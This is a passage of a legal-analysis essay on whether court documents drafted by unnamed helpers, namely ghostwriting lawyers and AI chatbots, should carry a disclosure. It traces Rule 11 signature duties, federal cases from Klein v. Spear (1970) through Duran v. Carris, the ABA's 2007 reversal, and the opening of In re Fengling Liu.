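# Disclosure and accountability for hidden authors of official documents: ghostwriting lawyers and AI

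## What a signature promises and what a disclosure rule adds

A hidden author is a person or an AI system that drafts a document for someone else to sign or file, without the reader's knowledge. The best-known example in American courts is the ghostwriting lawyer, who drafts papers that a client then files as if unassisted. Federal judges have condemned that practice since 1970. AI systems now draft the same kinds of papers, along with some judicial orders and police reports, and courts and legislatures have begun to regulate this. One common response is a disclosure rule, which requires the document to state that a hidden author helped, and sometimes who or what it was. The dispute over such rules is largely about accountability, meaning that an identified person must answer for the content and can be penalised for it. A signature already identifies such a person, so the question is what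 a statement of authorship would add.

A tenant in Bakersfield, California, whose landlord has sued to evict has ten business days to file an answer on form UD-105. Kern County Superior Court's *Answer Packet* (2026) reproduces the four-page form with notes on how to fill it in. The tenant denies the landlord's statements, ticks defenses (such as that the home was not habitable or the landlord is retaliating) and writes out the facts behind each one. The judge may never consider a defense left off the form, according to California Courts' *Defenses you can use in an eviction court case*.

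Now suppose the tenant did not write the account of the broken heating. A lawyer may have drafted it for a small fee and left their own name off. The county's packet lists hiring an attorney just to fill out the forms as an option. Or a chatbot may have drafted it. According to Ezel's *File your eviction answer in 30 minutes, without a lawyer*, software will extract the facts from a tenant's own story and pre-fill UD-105 for $49. The Independent reported that Lynn White, a Long Beach tenant, lost an eviction case with a court-appointed attorney, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity to draft responses on appeal and won. Whoever or whatever drafted the account, the last page of the Bakersfield answer looks the same, with the tenant's printed name and signature.

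### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives a signature its force in federal court. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, traces the practice of signing to the English equity courts of Thomas More's day, when a lawyer who signed vouched for little more than proper form. The idea that the lawyer also vouched for good grounds apparently emerged in the 1800s.

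The modern rule requires much more. An attorney of record must sign every paper, or the party must if they have no attorney. Whoever presents the paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances": the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay; its legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous case for changing it; its factual claims are supported by evidence, or probably will be after investigation; and its denials are warranted on the evidence or reasonably reflect a lack of information.

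The signer promises to have checked the paper, but does not guarantee that it is right or state who wrote it. A lawyer may sign a colleague's draft but cannot delegate the duty to check it. The Supreme Court held in 1989, in a case Richmond quotes, that the signer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment".

Evictions go to state court, so the Bakersfield tenant's signature falls under the California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 128.7* (2023), which follows the federal text closely. Other states have also copied the federal text. The Tennessee Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 11.02*, for example, binds an "unrepresented party" as well as an attorney. The tenant also signs UD-105 a second time, declaring under penalty of perjury that they have read the answer and that it is true and correct. Unlike federal Rule 11, this declaration contains no qualification about knowledge,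 belief or reasonable inquiry.

Under both the federal and the Californian text, a judge may sanction a lawyer, firm or litigant who breaks the rule or "is responsible for the violation" (the Californian text uses the plural). The sanction can be a fine, the other side's legal fees or a non-monetary order such as striking a claim, and it should go no further than deterrence requires. The California section bars money sanctions against a represented party for a baseless legal argument, presumably because legal argument is the lawyer's business, but it doesn't protect a party who appears alone. If the chatbot put a baseless legal theory into the answer, the tenant can be ordered to pay.

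It is disputed whether a judge can also sanction a lawyer who drafted a document but did not sign it. Richmond cites *Mejía v. Robinson*, a 2018 New York federal decision in which the judge held that the plaintiff, not the ghostwriting attorney, carried Rule 11's obligations for a ghostwritten memorandum. In *Ghosting*, Goldschmidt (2018), a criminal justice professor and long-standing defender of ghostwriting, takes the opposite view, citing the rule-drafting committee's notes, which provide for sanctions on people responsible for a violation even if someone else presented the document to the court. The rule's wording seems to favour Goldschmidt, although the phrase about responsibility also ordinarily applies to the firm of a lawyer who did sign.

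In practice, the judge has to find the helper first. Richmond recounts a 2021 Ohio federal case, *Metron Nutraceuticals v. Cook*, in which a defendant without a lawyer filed a brief that read as if someone with legal training had written it. Asked in court, he first said he had written it himself, then said he had help from people whose names he could not recall. The judge ordered a sworn declaration, which named a paralegal at the law firm of a co-defendant's attorney. The judge could order that attorney to explain why he had not violated Rule 11 only after learning this. If the helper had been a chatbot, the inquiry would have ended sooner, because a chatbot is not an attorney, law firm, or party subject to Rule 11.

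### Limited-scope help and generous reading

A lawyer who drafts a document without signing it may have nothing to hide, because often the client has bought only the drafting. In limited-scope or "unbundled" help, lawyer and client agree that the lawyer will do one part of the work, such as giving advice, researching a point, drafting a document or appearing at a single hearing. The client typically pays for that service when the lawyer provides it, instead of putting down a retainer for the whole case. *In Defense of Ghostwriting* (Goldschmidt, 2002) gives the attractions as lower cost and control over one's own case. Control matters even to people with money. Forrest Mosten, the lawyer who did most to promote unbundling, thought that many people who represent themselves could afford a lawyer and did not want one. In a seventeen-month trial at the University of Maryland's law clinic, clients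 rated their satisfaction with such help between 8.1 and 8.8 out of 10, though these ratings do not measure whether they won their cases.

Rule 11 makes signing unattractive to a lawyer hired on these terms because it has no exception for limited work. A lawyer paid for one afternoon's drafting who signs the paper takes on the full duty of inquiry for it. Richmond advises lawyers who do not want that duty not to sign or present the paper, but warns that secret drafting can itself lead to sanctions and discipline.

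Authorship also matters because judges read the papers of a pro se litigant, a person who conducts a case without a lawyer of record, more generously than they read a lawyer's. The usual authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). An Illinois inmate without a lawyer sued prison officials who had put him in solitary confinement after he hit another prisoner. He alleged that they had denied him due process and that sleeping on the cell floor with only blankets had aggravated a foot injury and a circulatory ailment. The trial court dismissed the complaint before he could present any evidence, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. It held his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers" and allowed him to offer proof, but expressed no view on whether his allegations were true.

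So *Haines* gives a clumsy writer only a hearing. But the justices contrasted such a writer's papers with those "drafted by lawyers", and the Bakersfield answer fits neither category well if a lawyer wrote it. The person who signed it is someone the leniency is meant for, but the writing doesn't need it. A chatbot's draft is just as hard to classify, because it may be fluent and well organised and still come from someone with no legal training.

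The drafting lawyer also has professional duties. Most appear in the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that states adapt into binding rules.

- Rule 1.2(c) allows a lawyer to limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent.
- Rule 1.6, in the wording of the American Bar Association (2024), bars a lawyer from revealing information about the representation without the client's informed consent, subject to certain exceptions.
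- Rule 3.3 contains the duty of candor, under which a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to a court or leave uncorrected their own earlier false statement on a material point, one capable of affecting how the court should decide.
- Rule 8.4(c) prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation in general.

The first two rules give the lawyer reasons to stay silent, while the other two raise the question of whether silence misleads the judge. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* allows the ghostwriter to stay silent if the limit on representation is reasonable and the client consents, but warns that some courts may require disclosure anyway. None of these rules binds the tenant or a chatbot.

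### Four things a rule can demand

The word "disclosure" covers at least four different demands that could apply to the tenant's answer, and a legislature or court can adopt any one of them without the rest.

The mildest disclosure states only that the tenant had help. The answer would include a line such as "Prepared by a lawyer licensed in State X", which is Goldschmidt's example, or a line stating that the tenant used AI. The judge would then know not to treat the text as a layperson's unaided work, but would not know whom to call or whether anybody had checked the dates, and the drafts might no longer exist.

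A rule can instead require disclosure of the helper's identity. California already does this for unlawful detainer assistants, whom Siskiyou County's *Unlawful Detainer Assistant* defines as individuals who give help or advice in an eviction case for compensation. Assistants must register with the county, and individuals must buy a $25,000 bond. The California Business and Professions Code's *California § 6408* (2026) requires their name and registration number on the papers they prepare. Item 7 of UD-105, which every tenant must complete, has boxes for whether such an assistant helped for pay and space for the assistant's details. A bond and a registration number are most useful to a tenant whom an assistant has cheated, so the rules are probably meant more to protect clients than to inform judges.

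Item 7 has no box for a lawyer. Under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.37. Nondisclosure of attorney assistance in preparation of court documents* (2007), a lawyer who only drafts a document need not disclose that work in it. The tenant must name the lawyer only when asking the court for an award of attorney's fees for the drafting, and must then also report the time or other basis for billing, the tasks and the amount. That request reveals both that a lawyer helped and who it was, but it can come months after the tenant files an answer that mentions no help. It is unclear whether a paid service that pre-fills the form counts as an "assistant" under item 7. A free chatbot takes no compensation, so it seems to fall outside the item.

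A verification rule requires the filer to check the content, or certify having checked it, regardless of who or what drafted it. The tenant's signature and oath already amount to such a rule. A tenant who checks the draft against rent receipts and repair requests has fulfilled the rule's purpose, even if the judge never learns that a lawyer or chatbot drafted it. A tenant could also disclose that ChatGPT drafted the document without having checked any of it.

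Finally, a rule can require someone to keep the drafts or logs. UD-105 has no such requirement. Suppose California required tenants to save their chatbot conversations for a year. The answer would look the same to the judge, but if the landlord later showed that a repair request described in it had never existed, the log could reveal whether the tenant had told the chatbot about the request or the chatbot had added it. Such a record can exist even if nobody declared the help or checked the text.

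### Three hypotheses about disclosure

Arguments for and against disclosure rules rest on three hypotheses about what happens once a reader learns about the hidden author. More than one may hold for the same rule.

One hypothesis is that disclosure improves scrutiny. A judge who knows that a chatbot drafted the tenant's answer might ask to see the repair requests, or look up a case before relying on it. Good evidence would be a comparison of similar papers with and without a declaration, showing that readers caught more real errors in the declared papers, or caught them sooner. A hallucinated citation, an AI-produced reference to a case or quotation that does not exist, is a convenient test because anyone can look it up. But one exposed citation in one declared paper proves little, since the landlord's lawyer might have found it without the declaration. If judges collect declarations and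 then read the papers as they always have, that counts against the hypothesis.

Disclosure may also shift responsibility. The evidence would be a penalty that falls on a different person, or changes in size, because the helper was known. A named lawyer might have to answer for a draft that would otherwise have cost only the tenant. Or a tenant might blame the chatbot and receive a lighter penalty, which would reduce accountability because no one can fine the chatbot. If the tenant pays the same amount with or without the declaration, disclosure has not shifted responsibility.

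The remaining hypothesis is that disclosure mainly produces stigma and evasion. Stigma would show up as a disclosure penalty, a drop in trust or ratings when an author admits using AI. To measure it, researchers need readers to judge the same text with and without an AI label. If AI-drafted answers are worse on average, some extra suspicion is justified. Evasion would show up as fewer people declaring help than getting it, or as lawyers giving up limited-scope drafting to avoid being named.

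That gap is hard to measure because, as Goldschmidt concedes, there is no way of knowing how much undisclosed ghostwriting goes on. Richmond reports that judges do not treat good grammar as proof of a lawyer's help, and that they tend to accept a litigant's denial unless there is evidence against it. A court that receives very few declarations may therefore have very few people using hidden help or a great many who don't disclose it, and it would need an independent measure of use to tell which.

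## Federal judges against the ghostwriting lawyer, 1970 to 2001

The first written judicial objection to ghostwriting seems to come from Judge Cooper (1970), in *Klein v. Spear, Leeds & Kellogg*, a federal case in New York. The plaintiff, Ernest Klein, had filed well over thirty lawsuits in five or six years, and this one named a dozen defendants, including several brokerage firms. Cooper had an unverified statement that one or more lawyers were drafting Klein's papers, and the papers' bulk and phrasing inclined him to believe it. He condemned the practice if it was occurring. In a passage that Goldschmidt quotes at length in *In Defense of Ghostwriting*, he complained that neither the court nor the other side could tell whom they were dealing with. He also objected that a hidden lawyer could attack another member of the bar "without showing his face". He may have been thinking of Sidney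 Bobbe, a defendant who was also the lawyer for two of the others.

Cooper cited no ethics rule against ghostwriting and did not order Klein to name anyone. He disposed of some of Klein's claims and, with open regret, let others continue. The next year, a different New York judge in another of Klein's suits called ghostwriting "grossly unfair", again in a passing remark.

Lloyd Ellis, a prisoner in Maine who had pleaded guilty, asked for a free transcript so that he could look for errors in his case. The federal appeals court for the region refused. In *Ellis v. State of Maine*, Chief Judge Aldrich (1971) added a point "not for this case, but with an eye to the future". Ellis had claimed complete ignorance of the law, then filed a brief that someone with legal knowledge had plainly written. Aldrich did not mind if the writer was a "jailhouse lawyer", a fellow prisoner who has picked up some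 law. He feared that licensed lawyers were writing such briefs and escaping the duty to vouch for them. A lawyer who prepared any substantial part of a brief must sign it, he wrote, and the court might insist on it. He wanted lawyers to answer for the briefs they wrote. If he had been worried that prisoners with help would get too generous a reading, he would have had to object to skilled jailhouse lawyers too.

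The opinion that later judges cite most is Judge Kane's (1994) in *Johnson v. Bd. of County Com'rs County of Fremont*, a Colorado case. Three dispatchers and a deputy, all women, accused Bob Cheek, the sheriff of Fremont County, of sexual harassment. They first sued him as sheriff and later added a claim against him personally. A lawyer defended him only in his official role. On the personal claim, Cheek asked for more time "pro se" while a state court considered whether the county board had to provide him with a lawyer. At a hearing in October 1994, he confirmed that Brenda Jackson, the county attorney, had written his requests. Jackson already represented the board, which was Cheek's co-defendant, so this was not a case of low-cost help for a poor litigant. Kane found the conduct inappropriate but imposed no sanctions because there was no clear precedent. In 1996 an appeals court affirmed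 his decision in part and disapproved it in part.

Judge Morgan (1997), in *Laremont-Lopez v. Southeastern Tidewater Opportunity Center*, dealt with a case closer to ordinary limited-scope work. Lawyers at one Virginia firm had unsuccessfully helped four people with employment complaints before a federal agency and did not want to take the cases to court. Instead, they drafted the court complaints, in at least three cases for a flat fee, and the clients signed them. According to Goldschmidt, the firm's courier delivered some of the complaints, and the firm paid some filing fees from its own escrow account. One plaintiff kept telling the deputy clerk that the firm represented him, while the firm said it did not. When the clerk asked for a letter to clear this up, the firm sent one that did not mention it had drafted the complaint.

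Morgan held that the practice was improper but punished nobody, since he found no intent to mislead. He also objected that the lawyers had avoided a local rule requiring a lawyer who has appeared in a case to get the court's permission before leaving it. He suggested that a lawyer hired only to draft should sign the complaint and file a motion to withdraw with it. This would reveal the lawyer's name, but the lawyer would have to stay on the case if the judge denied the motion.

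### *Duran v. Carris*

These opinions contained warnings but no penalties. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Colorado and New Mexico, turned the warning into a holding. Dean Carris and two companies wanted to build a subdivision next to Arthur Duran's land in New Mexico, and the two sides disagreed about an easement and the boundary. Duran sat on the county committee reviewing the subdivision. He alleged that Carris had offered him the disputed land cheaply in return for his vote, and had told him that in Chicago "he wouldn't be around". After two state lawsuits, Duran sued in federal court under RICO, a statute aimed at organised crime. The trial judge dismissed the case and Duran appealed, filing his brief pro se.

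The defendants told the appeals court that Harry Snow, Duran's former attorney, had written the brief, and they asked for sanctions. The court ordered Snow and Duran to explain why it should not impose them. Snow had represented Duran in the trial court, and he said in their response that he therefore knew the case well enough to help with the appeal at a much lower fee.

The judges compared cheap or free legal work to rescue in the law of accidents. Nobody has to attempt a rescue, but anyone who does must do it properly. A lawyer therefore had to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law and "acknowledge the giving of his advice by the signing of his name". By staying off the record, Snow had obtained a generous reading for Duran and shielded himself from responsibility. The court called this a misrepresentation by both men.

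The Tenth Circuit admitted that it had never defined the "substantial" help that a lawyer must disclose, but it held that taking any part in drafting an appellate brief, however small, is substantial per se and that the lawyer must acknowledge it by signature. The judges did not explain why they treated briefs differently, though one likely reason is that an appeal depends so heavily on them. The court decided Duran's appeal without oral argument, so it had little else from him to consider.

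The court did not make Snow pay anything or go back and sign. It admonished him and warned that it might impose sanctions if he repeated the conduct. For future cases, it endorsed a 1987 New York City bar opinion that a lawyer must refuse to ghostwrite unless the client promises to disclose the help. According to Goldschmidt, that opinion required disclosure of only the lawyer's role, not the lawyer's name. The court thus cited a mild disclosure rule to support a signature requirement, which is much closer to a verification rule. Its own opinion is *per curiam*, meaning that no judge is identified as the author, although all three judges' names are on it.

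Learning about Snow's role did not change the Tenth Circuit's decision. The court affirmed the dismissal because Duran had described a single property dispute and no threat of continuing crime. Even with Snow's help, the brief lacked a full statement of the facts, and the judges had to assemble one from other documents, including the defendants' brief. Three months later, in *Barnett v. LeMaster*, which Goldschmidt summarises, the same court followed *Duran* and made a lawyer who had ghostwritten a motion take on more responsibility by ordering the lawyer to enter an appearance in the case.

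### Unfair advantage

Judges most often object that ghostwriting gives a litigant an unfair advantage. They read pro se papers generously to make up for the lack of a lawyer. A judge who doesn't know that a lawyer ghostwrote the papers still reads them generously, while holding the other side to the ordinary standard. In Morgan's phrase, this generosity ends up "skewing the playing field rather than leveling it". Kane thought the effect would spread through the whole case, because judges also give pro se litigants more latitude at hearings and trials.

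Goldschmidt replied in 2002 that the generous standard was hardly different from the ordinary one. Fifteen years before *Haines*, the Supreme Court had held in *Conley v. Gibson* (1957) that a judge may not dismiss a complaint unless the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify relief. That rule applied to complaints written by lawyers too. Generosity also matters only when a paper is obscure. If a lawyer has written it clearly, the judge doesn't need to read it generously, and if it lacks an essential element, it should fail no matter who wrote it. In either case the plaintiff can usually amend it. Goldschmidt thought that the party with a full-time lawyer has the real advantage, and that ghostwriting reduces it.

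This was a good reply for complaints in 2002, but it is weaker now because the Supreme Court has since required complaints to state plausible claims, as Goldschmidt himself noted in 2018. If the ordinary standard is stricter, a pro se litigant gains more from an exception to it. The reply also applies less well to other court filings. Duran's ghostwritten document was an appellate brief and Cheek's were requests for more time, and pro se litigants may get some leniency with those that other litigants did not get under *Conley*.

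The cases contain little sign of an advantage, though. Kane denied Cheek's second request for time because nobody had first conferred with the plaintiffs' lawyers, as a local rule required. In a 1997 Kansas case, *Wesley v. Don Stein Buick*, the plaintiff, who was in fact a lawyer, had signed some papers "Esq.," and the defendants wanted to know whether she was a lawyer or had a ghostwriter. The district judge refused to make her answer and promised to read her papers no less generously either way. Even the Tenth Circuit conceded that a litigant who had only had drafting help, especially in a trial court, might still deserve some leniency. That concession is hard to reconcile with its complaint that Snow had obtained leniency for Duran by concealment.

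Goldschmidt also argued that ghostwriting is usually obvious, so judges can adjust without a declaration. But a case he cites, *Somerset Pharmaceuticals v. Kimball* (Florida, 1996), shows that a judge who relied on style could penalise a litigant who had no ghostwriter. The plaintiff asked the court to strike the papers that a pro se defendant had filed over two years, on the ground that a lawyer must have written them. The court found that the defendant had written them himself, in a style he had learned from his former lawyer's filings.

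### Escape from Rule 11

Aldrich's objection applies however judges read the papers. A lawyer who drafts a paper without signing it vouches for nothing, and the client who signs it may not know whether the legal argument is sound. The objection had more force in 1971 than it does now. A prisoner's signature on a ghostwritten brief certified very little then, because Rule 11's certification did not extend to everyone who signs until the rule was amended in 1983.

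Morgan considered what would happen if the claims in one of the Virginia complaints turned out to be frivolous. The plaintiffs could say that they had paid lawyers to get the complaint right, and the lawyers could say that they had not signed it. The court would have to spend time finding out who was responsible before it could sanction anyone. Morgan accepted that the lawyers had not broken the plain language of Rule 11, but thought that their practice undermined its purpose.

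Goldschmidt answered that Rule 11 already lets a judge sanction a ghostwriter who is responsible for a violation. He cited the 1993 committee notes, as he does in his later article. He would let a judge demand the ghostwriter's name only with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken Rule 11, so most ghostwriters would never have to disclose their role.

The notes offer weaker support than Goldschmidt suggests. Their example is a government agency or other institution that closely restricts the lawyers it employs, where the hidden person controls the lawyer who signed, whereas in ghostwriting the hidden person is the lawyer. A judge must also notice that something is wrong before asking who did it, and by then the other side may have paid to answer a bad filing. Goldschmidt's proposal therefore allows punishment afterward but does less to make an anonymous lawyer careful from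 the start.

Still, the judges were mostly worried about something that had not happened. According to Goldschmidt, none of the harm or confusion in the cases came from a badly drafted ghostwritten pleading. He also pointed out that judges tolerate many others who direct a case without appearing in it, such as law partners, in-house counsel and insurance claims managers. That comparison seems weaker, because in those cases a lawyer of record has usually signed the paper and must answer for it.

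### Misleading the court

The most serious accusation is dishonesty. On this view, a litigant who files pro se is telling the judge that no lawyer has helped. The help is a material fact because the judge relies on that claim when deciding how to read the filing. A lawyer who knows this and stays silent therefore breaches the duty of candor, or at least takes part in a misrepresentation.

The early opinions did not make this argument. Goldschmidt traces it to the years after 1978, when an informal ethics opinion of the American Bar Association called "extensive" undisclosed help improper but accepted that a lawyer could draft a pleading. The Tenth Circuit took its version from a 1999 law review article by John Rothermich, which it quoted at length. Rothermich wrote that silence "could" violate the duty of candor and was "likely" to count as misconduct. The court dropped these qualifications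 and found a misrepresentation. It also left out his warning, which Goldschmidt quotes, against stifling new kinds of legal practice with rules designed for full representation.

Goldschmidt replied that judges had assumed deception without looking for it. None of the rules they cited mentions ghostwriting, and the official commentary on the duty of candor refers to "advocates", which suggests lawyers who appear in court. He also objected that judges inferred an intent to deceive from silence alone, even though Morgan had found no such intent in the lawyers before him. A California federal judge also found no such intent in *Ricotta v. State of California* (1998), and declined to hold a lawyer in contempt for writing between 75 and 100 percent of a litigant's response. But under the commentary, silence can sometimes amount to a misrepresentation, and Goldschmidt acknowledged that it gives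 no examples.

A ghostwritten paper filed pro se is accurate if "pro se" means that the litigant has no lawyer of record, but false if it means that no lawyer has helped. The accusation also depends on the claim of unfair advantage, because authorship is material only if knowing it could change how the judge decides. The American Bar Association sided with Goldschmidt on this in 2007.

A court can remove the ambiguity by asking litigants whether an attorney helped them. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, where Morgan sat, a pro se litigant now fills in the *Local Rule 83.1(M) Certification*, declaring under penalty of perjury either that no attorney prepared or helped to prepare the document, or which attorneys did. The court's *Pro Se Litigant Reference Handbook* (2024) calls this a "Ghostwriting Certificate". A litigant who hides a ghostwriter on the form has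 lied, which is much easier to judge than silence. But the litigant is the one who risks perjury, whereas the court in *Duran* put the duty to sign on the lawyer. A litigant could also truthfully declare that no attorney helped with a document drafted entirely by a chatbot.

### Counting the opinions

Goldschmidt later examined how typical these cases were. In a 2011 study of 96 ghostwriting decisions, he found no specific harm in any of them, only general allegations of undue advantage. For his 2018 article, he and his students collected 179 published and unpublished federal and state opinions from 1970 to 2016 and reported the same result. They excluded cases about lawyers who ghostwrite expert reports and cases in which a judge had asked a lawyer to draft the court's own order. Federal trial courts issued 67 percent of the opinions, and state courts of all levels issued 12 percent.

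Courts opposed ghostwriting in 53 percent of the opinions. They expressed no view in another 36 percent, often because the subject had come up in passing or nobody had substantiated the accusation. They had reservations in 8 percent and accepted the practice in some form in only about 4 percent, usually on condition of disclosure. Roughly four in five of the courts that took a position were opposed.

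The courts themselves raised the issue in 44 percent of cases and opposing counsel in 30 percent. In 11 percent, the litigant's own papers revealed the lawyer's help. These figures suggest that judges had their own objections to ghostwriting, contrary to Goldschmidt's 2002 claim that the complaints come mainly from lawyers who want to keep their advantage over pro se litigants.

Courts that objected to ghostwriting seldom did much about it. They imposed no sanctions in 54 percent of the cases. They sanctioned the ghostwriter or threatened to in 32 percent, and did the same to the litigant in 7 percent. Goldschmidt counted threats and actual penalties together, so the share of ghostwriters who received more than a warning like Snow's must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Courts withdrew the generous reading in only 3 percent of the cases, or about five opinions. That is surprising if unfair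 advantage was the main concern, because reading the paper strictly is the obvious remedy and requires no sanction.

None of these percentages measures what judges in general think. A judge who disapproves of ghostwriting has more reason to write an opinion, if only as a warning, than one who accepts it and can simply decide the case. This point, which Goldschmidt quotes from a 2017 book on ghostwriting by John Knapp and Azalea Hulbert, suggests that 53 percent overstates the opposition among judges.

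The same bias weakens his finding about harm. An opinion mentions ghostwriting only if somebody noticed or suspected it, and a judge who knows about it can stop being lenient toward the litigant. The unfair advantage that Kane described would be greatest where the judge never found out, and those cases cannot appear in the sample. Many judges who wrote about ghostwriting also treated the concealment as wrong in itself, so the other side had little reason to prove that it had been harmed.

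## The bar's change of mind and the state rules that followed

The American Bar Association reversed its position on ghostwriting in 2007, while most federal judges kept theirs. The association's ethics committee publishes opinions on lawyers' professional duties, which do not bind courts or state disciplinary bodies but which many state bar committees follow. In 1978 the committee decided that a lawyer must not secretly give a pro se litigant extensive help. In 2007 it decided that a lawyer could, and several states then changed their own positions.

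### Informal Opinion 1414

The lawyer in the 1978 opinion did far more than draft a complaint. According to Goldschmidt, he wrote pleadings and memoranda for a litigant, advised him and sat in on his trial, all without entering an appearance. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Opinion No. 98-1* (1998) adds that nobody disclosed his role until he sat in on the trial.

The committee concluded that the lawyer had taken part in a misrepresentation by the litigant. But it accepted that a lawyer might prepare a pleading for someone who was otherwise acting alone. The extent of the help mattered, but the committee did not define "extensive". It cited the two opinions in Klein's lawsuits and the one in Ellis's. Goldschmidt notes that none of the three identified a breach of a specific ethics rule. The committee later said that its 1978 position required disclosure that a lawyer had helped, but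 not the lawyer's name.

State and local committees then had to work out how much secret help was too much. In Maine, a lawyer turned down an employment discrimination case but drafted the complaint for a fee so the client could file it before the deadline. The state's ethics committee saw nothing wrong with this in 1988, but said the lawyer remained responsible to the client for making sure the complaint complied with Maine's version of Rule 11. New York City's bar decided in 1987 that drafting any pleading was substantial help, unless the lawyer only filled in a form designed for pro se litigants. The words "Prepared by Counsel" were enough to disclose this help.

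The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 613* (1990) went further and required the lawyer's name. The manager of a legal services office in a rural county could not find volunteers to defend poor people in divorce cases, many of them women with small children. The manager proposed to draft their answers and counterclaims, with a cover letter explaining that the office was doing nothing else for them. The committee approved, and warned against putting up barriers to legal advice "in the name of legal ethics". It required the name because it thought that "Prepared by Counsel" did not fulfil the purposes of disclosure, but it did not explain what those purposes were. A lawyer who drafted a complaint therefore might not have to disclose anything to the court in Maine, but had to add "Prepared by Counsel" according to New York City's bar and a name according to New York State's.

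### The argument of 2007

The committee withdrew its old opinion in the American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), also known as Formal Opinion 07-446. Its argument has five steps:

1. A lawyer must make sure that the court learns of the help only if the help is material. It is material if hiding it would make the client's conduct fraudulent or dishonest and so involve the lawyer in that conduct.
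2. If the help is good, the judge will notice it. If it is bad, the litigant gains no unfair advantage from it.
3. The litigant therefore gets no unwarranted leniency in either case, and the help is not material.
4. A lawyer who stays silent makes no statement to the court, so the silence is not dishonest. This changes if the client denies having had help and the denial is attributable to the lawyer.
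5. Rule 11 and similar rules impose duties only on a lawyer who signs. A ghostwriter doesn't sign, and so doesn't evade them.

The committee assumed that no law or court rule required disclosure. Any court that wanted to know about ghostwriters could still adopt a rule requiring it.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the committee did not use "material" consistently. It began by saying that legal help is not material "to the merits of the litigation". That is nearly always true, since the location of a boundary, for example, does not depend on who wrote the brief. But judges had complained that a false belief about authorship affected how they read the papers, and the committee needed the second step to answer that complaint.

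Douglas Richmond, Brian Faughnan and Michael Matula called the opinion "seriously flawed" in a 2011 book on lawyers' responsibilities in litigation, which the American Bar Association itself published. According to Goldschmidt, they argued that ghostwriting could well be material, because a lawyer may spot a defense the litigant would have missed or write an argument that keeps the case from being thrown out before trial. Goldschmidt's reply, "as if that were so bad", suggests little objection to such help.

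That criticism is fair, but a better answer is that a sound defense is equally sound whoever spotted it. The lawyer's help may decide the case, but it is material only if a judge who knew about it should have decided differently. The three critics would need an example of a ruling that ought to change once the judge learns of the lawyer, and the obvious candidate is a ruling that involves leniency.

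### Is good help always evident?

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The committee cited several authorities for it but quoted only one at length, a passage from Goldschmidt's 2002 article. Bhojani (2012), in *Attorney Ghostwriting for Pro Se Litigants*, disputed this step with examples of judges who could not tell whether a lawyer had drafted a litigant's papers. In one 2002 case, the Tenth Circuit found "an obvious legal sophistication" in the papers but could not reach a definite conclusion. Morgan had said in 1997 that his court could not confirm its suspicions about some plaintiffs. Bhojani also quoted Peter Cummins, a defense lawyer who wrote in 2011, years before a chatbot could draft a complaint, that he thought online resources had improved the papers of people without a lawyer.

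Much legal work also falls between good and bad. Suppose a lawyer drafts a clear complaint with one thin allegation. A judge who thinks a layperson wrote it may read the allegation generously and let the case proceed. The committee, borrowing from Goldschmidt, answered that a complaint missing an essential element should fail no matter who wrote it. But judges often disagree about whether an element is missing or only badly expressed, and leniency matters in those cases.

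The timing was also unlucky, because sixteen days later, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the Supreme Court began to tighten the ordinary standard for complaints. Leniency toward pro se litigants could therefore matter more, but it is unclear how much of it remains. Bhojani reports that lower courts generally cite the stricter standard for pro se complaints too. If they also apply it strictly, a ghostwriter's client has little leniency left to gain.

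In *Opinion 742* (2010), the New York County Lawyers' Association, which covers Manhattan, adopted the committee's reasoning. It added that a lenient reading does not help a litigant win and only makes it more likely that a judge will hear the case on its merits. That understates the benefit, because the other side has to pay for the next stage of a case that would otherwise have ended. The association also advised lawyers to be cautious and give notice when a judge or opponent is obviously giving the litigant special consideration for being unrepresented. Lawyers would not need this advice if judges always noticed good help and bad help were useless.

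The second step is probably right about most ghostwritten papers. It supports the conclusion that a lawyer's help is usually immaterial, but the committee concluded that it always is. It also weakens one argument against disclosure, because a label on a complaint reveals very little if the judge can already see that a lawyer wrote it.

### Silence and signatures

If the second and third steps fail in a particular case, the fourth is doubtful too. A lawyer who knows that the judge is being lenient because of a mistaken belief, and lets this continue, cannot easily claim that silence communicates nothing. The committee pointed out that the duty of confidentiality may prevent the lawyer from speaking. That is a good reason not to reveal the help without the client's consent, but a weaker reason for taking the job without asking for that consent. The New York City bar had told lawyers since 1987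 to insist on disclosure.

Goldschmidt defends the committee in other respects but disagrees with it on Rule 11. The committee wrote that a lawyer who helps a pro se litigant assumes no duty under the rule. Goldschmidt thinks it should have cited the rule-drafters' notes, on which he bases his own case for sanctioning ghostwriters. He also answers Richmond, Faughnan and Matula by citing *Lockary v. Kayfetz* (1992), in which a federal appeals court held that judges could use their inherent powers to sanction a nonprofit legal organisation that had controlled and paid for a lawsuit. But controlling and funding a lawsuit is a much larger role than drafting one document for a tenant.

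If the committee is right, the client is the only person who certifies anything to the court, which is close to what Aldrich complained about in 1971. Under the fifth step, the lawyer does not break Rule 11, but Aldrich's complaint remains. The New York County association tried to answer it by noting that ghostwriters must still obey the professional rules against frivolous litigation, and that a judge can order a litigant to reveal the lawyer's name. However, it described this power in connection with papers marked as prepared by a lawyer. If the papers are unmarked, the judge may not realise that there is a name to ask for.

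### *In re Fengling Liu*

The committee's opinion got its most important test in *In re Fengling Liu* (2011), a disciplinary case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Liu ran a law office that mainly handled immigration cases. The court noticed fourteen petitions, all filed by people without lawyers, that matched her office's petitions in substance and formatting. Each was about one paragraph long and asked the court to review a decision of the Board of Immigration Appeals. The deadline for filing such a petition was thirty days.

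Liu admitted that her office had helped to draft them. She said the petitioners could not afford her fee and she "could not see them miss the appeal deadline." She also hoped they would hire her once they had raised the fee, and many did.

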